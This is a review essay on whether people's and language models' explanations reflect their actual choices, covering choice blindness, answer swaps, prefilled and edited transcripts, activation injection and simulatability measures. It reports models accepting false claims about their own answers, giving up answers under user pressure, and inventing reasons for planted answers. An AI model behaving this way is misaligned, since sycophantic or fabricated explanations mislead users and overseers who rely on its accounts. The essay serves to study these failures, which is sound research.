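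The 69 justifications may not support Wu's description of them as evidence of implicit detection. The participants had read both responses moments earlier, and some may have typed their reasons from memory without properly reading the new page. If so, they remembered their choice but never registered a mismatch. In a small pilot for the 2005 face experiment, eye-tracking confirmed that 18 people looked at the photographs both while choosing and while explaining. Wu reports no comparable check.

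The exact split is also uncertain. After the first round of sorting, three more language-model raters reviewed only the justifications that seemed to come from the shown response, and Wu reclassified 13 trials as a result. If all 13 moved from the shown response to the original one, the first round would have been almost even, at 55 to 56. Wu sorted justifications only from the swap trials. Sorting those from unswapped trials too would have shown how often raters, by error or coincidence, trace a reason to a response that was neither chosen nor displayed. The 200 swaps also came from 50 people, so they are not 200 independent observations.

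Even a perfect sorting would not show how participants chose, as with the smiling face. A participant might have picked the Columbus answer because it came first, then justified it by citing its details.

### Noticing without objecting

*Restoring Sight in Choice Blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that some people notice a swap without saying so. Wu considers the distinction between silent noticing and not noticing immaterial for training chatbots, because both leave the same data. But it matters a great deal for testing whether reasons track choices. If someone knows they are holding the wrong photograph and politely explains it anyway, their answer gives little evidence of how they explain choices they believe are their own.

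Wu's results give some support to this worry. Forty percent of participants showed some form of awareness, and nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them. In the face experiment, many participants were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned the truth, so it seems unlikely that they had all been playing along.

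Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) object that experimenters give up on introspection too early. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, they repeated the face experiment, but had an expert interviewer guide participants through describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. So experiments that only ask people "why?" may underestimate how much they retain and can report about a choice.

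It is less clear that the guidance gave people access to the process of choosing. It made them dwell on their choice, which could help them recognise the wrong face even if they did not know what had attracted them to the right one. Their detailed descriptions of how they chose could also be partly reconstructions. To show that guided reports are accurate about causes, an experimenter would need independent knowledge of those causes.

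Detection also depends on more than memory for the option. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found something like the reverse of choice blindness. People rejected the outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, when an incorrect action had led to it. They apparently gave more weight to the action than to the face. If people check their choices partly in this way, a swap that leaves the expected action intact could go unnoticed even by someone who clearly remembers what they liked.

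### A wrong report or a new choice

Philosophers have pointed out that a person who explains the wrong option may have changed their mind, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they are mistaken about what they chose. The shopper who bought headphones A because they were cheaper opens the box, finds pair B, and says she wanted the longer battery life. She may be misreporting her choice, or she may have come to believe that she chose B and now prefer it for its battery life, without realising that the preference is new.

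If she has changed her mind, her reason may accurately describe what she wants now, but it is still wrong about why she chose A. An experimenter who asks only "why did you choose this?" can't tell which choice the answer is about.

Letting her choose again would help, but it wouldn't be decisive. If she picks B, that suggests she changed her mind, and Wu cites later work in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into subsequent choices. But a shopper who merely misremembers choosing B might choose it again to be consistent, and come to like it only afterwards. Some people may also misreport their choices while others change their minds.

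Giving the reason can itself contribute to the change. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) includes a 2018 study with Sivén and others in which participants came to believe they had expressed a political attitude that they hadn't. This could cause a lasting change in their attitudes, and the effect was much stronger when they also argued for the false attitude. A rationalization may therefore help create the preference it appears to describe. For example, someone tricked into defending a tax rise could later support one for the reasons they made up on the spot.

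An experimenter running an outcome swap on people may alter their later answers by asking them to give a reason for the choice. This matters if the experimenter then repeats the choice to find out what they "really" preferred. Strandberg's comparison suggests giving some participants the false feedback without asking them to justify it, which separates the effect of believing one made a choice from the effect of arguing for it.

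### Ordinary reasons

Without a swap, people see their original choice, so any conclusion about ordinary reasons has to be inferred from the swapped trials. Those trials confirm that people can be fluent and confident about a reason they have just made up. The claim that ordinary explanations are mostly rationalizations also assumes that people who invent a reason when their memory fails, or when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, would invent one when they remember the choice well and nothing contradicts that memory.

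People might instead use memory when they have it and improvise when they don't. Suppose a person clearly remembers why she made 70 out of 100 choices. If an experimenter swapped all 100, she might object to 50, keep her original reason for another 20, and rationalize the remaining 30. If the experimenter then excluded the swaps she objected to, her rationalization rate would be 30 out of 50, or 60%. Without any swaps, though, she could have given a true reason for 70 of the 100 choices.

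These numbers are invented, and the real proportion could be much lower. People may remember an option well without ever having known why they preferred it, as apparently happened with the shoppers who chose stockings by position. Measuring the proportion requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter leaves the person's choice as it was and varies what might have caused it, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the job applicant's file.

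## Swapping or withholding the outcome shown to a language model

An experimenter can swap the outcome shown to a language model in three ways. The first is to tell the model that it chose the other option while leaving its real answer visible in the conversation. The second is to edit the conversation so that the model seems to have given the other answer. The third is to write an answer for the model before it has given one, which developers call *prefilling*, and then ask why it gave that answer.

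A person in a swap experiment has to remember the choice, but a chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation as a record of it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that for a standard model with fixed parameters, the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) so far determines the model's internal state. The evidence a model can use to object to a swap therefore depends on what the swap leaves in the transcript.

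Suppose a model compares two CVs and picks the first, and the experimenter then says that it picked the second. If the model's reply is still in the transcript, the model can object by comparing the two statements, as any reader could. If the experimenter instead changes "first" to "second" in the reply, the text contains no trace of the change. The model could compare the CVs again and reach a different verdict from the edited one, but it might also find the second candidate defensible.

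A prefilled "second" puts the model in the same position as one edited in afterward, because the two transcripts are identical. An experimenter who edits the answer still has the original and can check whether the explanation fits it, whereas one who prefills the answer has only the probabilities that the model gave each option beforehand.

In both cases the text before the answer is unchanged, so the model's internal state up to that point is unchanged too. That state may include a prediction of what the model was about to output, which the model could in principle use.

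| Procedure | What the model can still use | How it could object |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false claim about the answer | The case, its real answer and any reasons it gave | Compare the claim with the transcript |
| Edit the answer | The case, the false answer and the state before the answer | Work through the case again, or consult its earlier prediction |
| Prefill the answer | The same as after an edit | The same as after an edit |
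| Hide the answer | The case and the state before the answer | It has no false answer to object to |

### A false claim about a visible answer

Wu, whose participants justified AI responses they had rejected, also tested 15 language models from eight providers. Each model chose one response from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next message congratulated the model on choosing the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

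These figures aren't comparable with the 91% of swaps that people failed to detect, because the people had no record of their choice, while the models had the whole exchange in their context.

A control condition used the same wording but named the response that the model had really chosen. This matters because some models might change their answers whenever anyone asks a follow-up question, even without a false claim. In another condition, the message named the real choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false claim.)

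So models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice usually gave up that choice when the user disagreed with it. Wu concludes that they were complying with the user, since they could readily retrieve what they had chosen. This seems right, though many of the pairs may have been close calls. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and deferring to a user on a close call is not obviously a mistake. Either way, any explanation a model gives after changing its choice is an explanation of the new choice.

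Compliance could also explain why some models accepted the false claim. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims. In the remaining case, it had preferred response B for steering the discussion towards a solution, and had called A unhelpful and vague. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and focused and criticised B as confusing, although its original reasons were still in the transcript.

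Wu then had the models first reply with only the label of the chosen response and no reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six still caught nearly every false claim. Wu's abstract describes acceptance as surging "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not most of the models.

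Wu interprets the results as showing that some models only matched the claim against their earlier reasoning, while the six robust ones re-read the two responses. But the six models' success is just as compatible with a simpler kind of text matching, because the label was still visible. A model that had written "B" and then read that it preferred A could object by comparing the two letters, without looking at either response again.

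Text matching explains the four models that did worse less well, because they could see the mismatched letters too. Perhaps a written argument for B makes it harder to go on to argue for A, or perhaps these models defer to the user unless they have already argued for a choice at length. Deleting the label as well would better test whether a model can recover its choice. Wu ran the models without random sampling, so a model that compared the responses again might well reach its original verdict and object for that reason.

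Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. "Weak" here means that the model had chosen the response that human annotators rejected, though it might have done so with great confidence. The result could mean that models are easier to talk out of answers that people consider wrong.

These rates measure acceptance, not the content of the reasons. GPT-4o-mini, one of the 15 models tested, sorted the replies into detections, acceptances and ambiguous cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with it on 95.8% of the trials that both classified. Wu did not check which of the two responses the models' reasons came from, so a model that accepted the false claim may still have cited details from its original choice, as many of the human participants did.

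### Hiding or replacing the earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared what a model does when it can and can't see its earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In the second prompt, they either left its answer visible or replaced it with "xx". They also included advice from a fictitious second model and stated its accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Then they asked Gemma for a final answer.

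Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With blank advice and a visible answer, it never changed its answer.

The researchers could also record the probability the model first gave to each option without leaving the model any record of it, which is impossible with people. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible than when it was hidden.

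To test whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it saw, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and then edited the transcript to replace its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was evidently reading the question again. But it kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, on a task chosen because the model could do it perfectly. Both percentages average over the different kinds of advice, so the advice may account for part of this.

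It is easy to check whether a number is even, so a model that reworks the case will find the edit. With two similar CVs, a model could rework the case properly and still find nothing wrong with the planted answer. We should therefore expect models to challenge edited transcripts less often when the choice is a matter of judgement, even if they are no worse at noticing errors.

The bias towards visible answers also depended on who was said to have given them. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the original bias to a drive for self-consistency. They measured choices and confidence, not explanations, but an experimenter could easily adapt their comparison by showing a model the same wrong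 answer twice, once as its own and once as another model's, and asking for the reasons behind it. Equally committed explanations in both cases would reflect a general ability to argue for an answer, but if the model defended the answer only when it was presented as its own, the attribution would partly explain the defence.

These results complicate withholding the outcome. A model that can't see its earlier answer may arrive at a different one and give reasons for that one instead. The experimenter can ask for the answer again along with the reasons and keep only the cases where the two answers agree. But the model can still rationalize an answer it has worked out itself, as in the study of persuasive images.

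### Reasons written after an answer

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models state an answer first, then write out the reasoning. Their method, MATCHA, slightly corrupts the question to find cases where the answer stays right but the reasoning goes wrong. One version inserts stray tokens into the question, then replaces some of them with whichever tokens should disturb the reasoning most and the answer least. The other keeps the words but slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model.

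The researchers tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and one of commonsense questions. Inserting the tokens produced a right answer with wrong reasoning on 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions that a model had originally answered correctly, averaged over the three datasets. Changing the internal numbers did so on 5.8% to 15.2%. The abstract says this happens "frequently", which slightly overstates these rates.

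The answers were also less robust than the title suggests. The inserted tokens turned about 30% to 50% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model (calculated by subtracting the researchers' reported rates from 100%). Of the answers that stayed correct, roughly a fifth came with wrong reasoning in four of the models, and about 6% in Qwen 2.5. Much of this seems to be what any garbled text would cause. For Llama-3-8B on one of the maths datasets, inserting random tokens produced a right answer with wrong reasoning 10.0% of the time, compared with only 14.7% for the full method.

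Jiang and colleagues take the mismatches as evidence that models rationalize answers they have already chosen, but their leading example suggests otherwise. In it, Joan has nine balloons, Sally has five and Jessica has two, and the model has to give the total. With the stray tokens added, a small DeepSeek model correctly answered 16. In its reasoning, it then counted a fragment of the noise, "Amps-bal", as a fourth person with two balloons, reached 18, and wrote that this didn't match the answer.

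This reasoning followed the corrupted question and contradicted the answer it was supposed to justify. A model competently rationalizing its answer would have made the numbers add up to 16. The mismatch shows that the answer and the reasoning came from at least partly separate computations, but it doesn't show that the model composed the reasoning to fit the answer. Other examples look more like fitting, such as a chain that replaced "Sophist" with "Sophocles" before reaching the correct answer.

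MATCHA also never shows a model an answer other than its own. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) does, by giving models a student's wrong answer and having them write the reasoning that might have led to it. The models often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the required answer, which the paper calls "correct-then-fudge". One derived 18 and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to get 36. Another correctly found 10 and then subtracted something for no reason to get 4.

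The models were told which answer to reach, so this doesn't show what they do when asked about an answer they take to be their own. It does show an advantage of using problems with checkable steps. The text before the fudged step contains the answer the model would have given without the swap, so a reader can see where the model's own solution ends and the rationalization starts, which isn't possible with a justification for hiring the second candidate.

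### A forced word and the state before it

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on whether models can report on their own internal states. Anthropic announced the research in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). In one experiment, Claude models saw a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the models whether they had meant to say it or had said it by accident. They typically called it an accident.

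A model could disavow a forced word in two ways. It could reread the sentence and infer that "bread" was unlikely, or it could use the prediction it had made before the word appeared. To distinguish these, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" to the model's activity on the text before the forced word, leaving the text itself unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then disavowed the word less often and sometimes claimed that it had intended to say it.

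Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. In one, the added pattern represented a different random word, to test whether any interference would make the model more accepting. In another, Lindsey added the "bread" pattern only after the forced word, during the follow-up question, and it had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the added pattern hadn't overwritten it.

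The size of the effect depended on the strength of the added pattern and where in the model Lindsey added it, so there is no single success rate. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in disavowals, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models by their largest drops across all settings, measured against whichever control had fewer disavowals. That baseline is strict, but picking the best of many settings could make chance variation look like a small effect. The 20% success rate that Wu quotes from Lindsey comes from a separate experiment, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added to their activity.

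The result is good evidence that these models use more than the visible text, but weaker evidence that they consult an earlier intention. The "bread" pattern was added on the sentence itself, so a model that recomputed from the sentence what it would have said might also find "bread" more likely. Being able to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because the added pattern could still affect that computation when the model reads the sentence correctly. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between recomputing an answer from the raw text and consulting a stored intention.

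When a model did accept the forced word, it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one example it gave this explanation confidently, and in another it seemed to find its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it. So even if a model can tell whether it was about to say something, it may not be able to say why. Being able to tell could help it object to an outcome swap, but a test of explanations is about whether it can say why.

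Forced random words are also unusually easy to disown. "Bread" is a very unlikely response to an unrelated sentence, whereas either candidate might be a likely response to a pair of CVs. If an experimenter forced a model to choose the second candidate, a model that relies on its answer's improbability would have much less evidence that the choice was forced.

### Later work on forced outputs

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) manipulates a model's apparent intentions. The model receives a prompt that leaves the topic open, writes about a topic it chooses, and then judges whether someone else supplied the text. The model stores internal entries for the user's prompt and consults them when it processes later text. The researchers replaced these entries with ones from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. When the new entries clashed with the topic the model had chosen, it wrongly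 reported that someone else had supplied the text. When the researchers did insert text and made the stored entries match it, they suppressed the model's correct detection of the insertion.

This extends Lindsey's finding, because it can create a false alarm as well as remove a true one. It is similarly ambiguous, though, because the replacement entries came from a prompt that asked for a specific topic. The model may have judged that the text didn't fit the request, rather than recognising that it hadn't planned to write it.

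Two other follow-ups concern a separate test, which is whether a model notices an added concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models detected added concepts at moderate rates with no false positives, and the ability came from the training that follows initial training on text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open-source models, but found that the models could often tell something was wrong without being able to identify it, and tended to name common, concrete concepts instead.

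If the same is true of swapped answers, a model could correctly object that "something is off about this answer" and then give a false account of what it would have chosen. Experimenters should therefore score the objection and the account separately.

A model might also recognise a planted answer by its style, especially if it is a paragraph long. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that have a model rephrase a passage in its own style while keeping the same position, arguments and approximate length. Rephrasing a planted answer this way before the test would make style a less useful clue.

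### When there was no choice to report

An outcome swap assumes the model made a real choice for its explanation to track. Shkolnikov shows this assumption can fail. He gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". He supplied the "DONE" himself, asked further questions, then asked which option the model had chosen.

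The models' answers were spread across the ten options. Every run with the same transcript had the same internal state before the final question, so one run can't have contained a secret choice of 3 while another contained a secret choice of 7. The runs differed only once the model produced its answer. Shkolnikov argues that this also explains apparent "drift", in which a model reports different secret choices at different points in a game. Luo and colleagues had interpreted it as a change in the model's internal belief.

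For comparison, he stated a secret choice in the prompt. The models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that choice, and when he asked for the value behind it, they were right in all 160 cases. In another condition, he let a model pick an option at random and left the pick in the conversation. The model's later answers followed it about 99% of the time. These results show that the models can keep to a choice that is written down, but this requires no introspection because they can read the choice back.

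The explanations followed the same pattern. Once a choice was in the transcript, the models explained that choice. When the prompt also gave a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, they repeated it. These explanations are suspect because a random draw had selected the choice from several options the model was prepared to choose. Explaining the recorded choice is not in itself a sign of rationalization, since a truthful explainer would do so too.

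None of this contradicts Lindsey. Before a model answers, its state can contain a strong prediction, which will be the same in every run, but not the result of a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

The problem can easily arise in hiring. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 50% probability, and the random draw picks the first. When asked why, it cites her more relevant experience. Her experience may have helped make her a credible choice, but it didn't decide between the two candidates. If an experimenter then edits the answer to name the second candidate and the model defends her just as fluently, this doesn't show that the model lost track of a preference, because it had none between the two. An experimenter can find such cases in advance by looking at the model's probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or by running the same prompt many times. If the model picks the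 first candidate in 98 runs out of 100, it has a stable preference that a true explanation should account for.

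## Exchanging or withholding a finished explanation

An experimenter can also test a finished explanation without changing the explainer. One test compares how well observers predict the explainer's choices when they see the explanation and when they don't. Another replaces the explanation with one from a different explainer that made the same choice, and checks whether the observers' predictions get worse.

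Suppose a hiring model writes that it chose a candidate for her experience. If this is true, an observer who reads it should be better at guessing which of two other candidates the model will choose. Researchers call an observer's ability to predict a model *simulatability*. The experimenter can check the predictions against the model's other choices without knowing what happened inside the model.

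### Giving away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, an observer reads the explanation and predicts the choice it explains. An explanation such as "the first candidate has more relevant experience" reveals which candidate the model chose, so the observer can predict the choice perfectly without learning anything about how the model decides. This problem is called *label leakage*.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed an early correction. They first check whether the observer can work out the model's output from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, they take the observer's accuracy with the case and the explanation, and subtract the accuracy with only the case. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of the two gains:

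LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose an observer guesses a two-way choice correctly half the time, and that 80 of 100 explanations give away the answer while the other 20 are useless. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, a raw gain of 40 points. Ignoring lucky guesses, the gain is 50 points in the leaking group and 0 in the other, so the LAS, the average of the two, is 25 points. If only 20 explanations leaked, the raw gain would fall to 10 points, but the LAS would still be 25. An explainer therefore can't improve its score by leaking more often. However, the score is still above zero, even though none of these explanations reveals anything about the process.

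Asking observers to predict the model's answer in a different case avoids much of this problem. They see the original case and answer with or without the explanation, so the explanation gets no credit for revealing that answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this idea to language models, but measured observers' accuracy only with the explanation. Without a comparison, high accuracy could just mean that the model was easy to predict.

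The explanation can still reveal facts that determine the answer in the second case. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the original and follow-up questions were about the same passage. One model's reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which helped a judge predict that the model would decline to say when the office was founded. Anyone who had read the passage carefully could have supplied that fact.

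The second case must also be close enough to the first for the explanation to apply. A model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. This doesn't help an observer predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

### Predicting a model with and without its explanation

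Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including some of the strongest available at the time of the experiments in January 2026. Newer models have since overtaken them.

The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, three concerned income, employment and bank marketing, and one consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers generated the dilemmas. In the other six datasets, both cases in a pair were existing entries that differed in at most two features. Using existing entries helps avoid impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who went through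 menopause after 40.

Five language models acted as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A predictor saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, then predicted the model's answer to the second case. It made one prediction without the model's explanation and one with it. The researchers then calculated:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

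Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the predictors have gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is one third. A rise from 85% to 95% is also 10 points, but out of a possible 15, so the NSG is two thirds. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

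No explanation can make an inconsistent model perfectly predictable. The researchers estimated the highest possible NSG for two of the models by sampling many answers from each. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% against a maximum of 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% against 91.0%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%. For the ten models whose results are reported separately, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of pairs. One of these pairs involved a driving dilemma that GPT-5.2 answered. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but their definition includes pairs that the predictors would have got wrong even without the explanation.

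The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the baseline. Qwen3-0.6B almost always chose the same option within a dataset, so a predictor could learn a lot about it from a single answer and little more from its explanations. When the researchers compared predictions against a baseline without the original answer, Qwen3-0.6B's NSG went from the lowest in its family to the highest. Most of this increase came from the answer, but an experimenter could easily have credited it to the explanation.

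A positive gain also doesn't show that an explanation reveals how the model decides. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often answers would change. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them. Any text that made the original answer seem firm might have produced part of this reduction, even if it didn't give the model's real reasons.

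### Another model's reasons for the same answer

Mayne and colleagues used a same-answer swap to test whether any competent defence of an answer helps predictors equally. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same case, but still asked the predictors to predict the original model. If both explanations help equally, the swap shouldn't reduce the NSG.

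In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the fact that she had been there for less than two years. Claude gave several reasons, including her low salary and entry-level position. In the second case, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read that model's explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

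Most swaps made much less difference. The researchers used up to three of the strongest models from each family and obtained these averages:

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (percentage points) | Share of gain that survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
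| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

The last column is the second NSG divided by the first. The advantages are in points of NSG, so they look larger than they would as accuracy. With a baseline accuracy of about 72%, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points means roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100. All five advantages are statistically significant but small.

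*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for chains of thought. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised a judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models. This is a looser comparison, because the researchers apparently didn't require the models to have given the same original answer, and some of the models may have been harder to predict.

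### The gain that survives

Two models may decide in the same way, and then a true explanation of one model's choice is also true of the other's. If both GPT-5.2 and Claude had judged the employee mainly by how long she had worked there, swapping their explanations would have changed nothing, even if both explanations were completely faithful. We therefore can't conclude that about 90% of each explanation is rationalization.

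The gain that remains after the swap could also come from general information about the task. An explanation that correctly identifies which symptoms matter for heart disease could help a predictor answer the second case itself, and that answer might match the tested model's. Or the explanation might just stop the predictor from expecting a change. The swap can't distinguish these possibilities from shared ways of deciding, but it does show that most of the gain doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the model that made the choice.

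### Does the advantage come from self-knowledge?

Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have "privileged self-knowledge", information about their own decisions that an outsider can't get from their answers.

One alternative is that a reasoning model copies from its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. That would give it an advantage over an outsider without requiring access to the computation that produced the answer. Copying can't explain the Gemma result, because the Gemma 3 models don't write reasoning traces. But their advantage was the smallest, and it fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included all the Gemma models instead of the three strongest.

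The researchers also exchanged explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. The advantage of a model's own explanations was 3.4 points for Claude and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 13.2). With reasoning on, the advantages ranged from 4.7 to 6.6 points. Reasoning traces may have helped Claude somewhat, but they aren't necessary for the effect. Across all these settings, 72% to 90% of the gain remained after the exchange, so the two models' explanations were somewhat less interchangeable than the family averages suggest.

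Style is harder to rule out. A model might hedge more when a decision is close, and a predictor familiar with such hedging could infer that a small change would flip the answer. The swap replaces the original model's tone along with its reasons. An experimenter could have one model rewrite every explanation in the same style and with the same confidence, then repeat the swap. If the advantage persisted, it would more likely come from the reasons. The employee example suggests that the reasons sometimes matter, since the two explanations emphasised different attributes.

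It is also unclear whether the same predictors judged both kinds of explanation. According to the main text, all predictors came from outside both models' families, but the formulas in the appendix exclude only the tested model's family in one condition and only the other explainer's family in the second. Since some predictors gained more than twice as many points from explanations as others, a mismatch could account for part of such a small advantage.

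Even a genuine advantage could come from facts that a model learned about itself during training, rather than from looking back at a particular decision. Mayne and colleagues suggest this possibility in a summary on the forum LessWrong. For example, a model that has learned that it generally gives weight to how long someone has been in a job could give a useful explanation without any access to how it made this choice.

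A model might not need to know how it made a choice to give an explanation that matches it. If a model believes that new employees are more likely to quit, it can use that belief to answer the question and again to justify the answer. As Eftekharizadeh notes, the explanation comes from a separate computation. Because both computations happen in the same model, they could rely on the same belief without the second drawing on the first. The swap would still show an advantage for the model's own explanations, because a model from another family may have different beliefs about employees.

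*Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a model with a second model trained to explain it. The second model still explained the first less well than the first explained itself, and its explanations fitted its own behaviour better than the first model's. This is good evidence that a model's explanations and behaviour are connected, but we would also expect these results if both relied on the same beliefs.

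How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A correct account of a hiring model's general criteria may be enough for someone who wants to predict its future decisions, but someone investigating why it rejected a particular applicant needs to know whether those criteria, rather than where she appeared in the prompt, led to the rejection.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

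Another problem is that a language model acting as predictor may largely ignore the explanations and solve the task itself (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, September 2026).

The researchers studied explanations of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. They gave four language models with up to 15 billion parameters descriptions of the task and, in most conditions, explanations or examples of a classifier's decisions. The models then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier categorized exactly half of them correctly. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%.

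Predictors given only the task description and category names scored above 70% on several datasets. To do this, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Perhaps the same texts were hard for both the classifier and the predictors. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only a little.

The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. One method associated the category "dentist" with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. The two methods had the same average score, 71.2%, on a task that involved distinguishing dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling predictors to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

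Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" makes predictors learn what each label means, but it also brings back the problem that Hase and colleagues tried to correct. Poché and colleagues created a mock explanation that only linked each label to its category name, such as Class_0 to "surgeon". Under these conditions, it outperformed every real method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier made its decisions.

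Bypass is more likely to hide useful information than to inflate NSG, because NSG subtracts the accuracy that predictors achieve without an explanation. If a predictor ignores the explanation, NSG will be zero whether the explanation is faithful or invented, so a low score can't show that an explanation is uninformative.

Bypass could also make a swap look less harmful than it is. A predictor that relies only on how confidently an explanation is worded in support of the original answer will benefit almost equally from either model's explanation. The advantages in Mayne and colleagues' swap may therefore understate how much information the explanations contained about the particular model.

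In that experiment, explanations made all five predictors more accurate, but by different amounts. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points with them. The other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. The difference remains after normalization, since these figures imply an NSG of 23% to 24% for the first two and 33% to 36% for the others. The comparison is rough because the two stronger predictors made far fewer predictions, but NSG clearly depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

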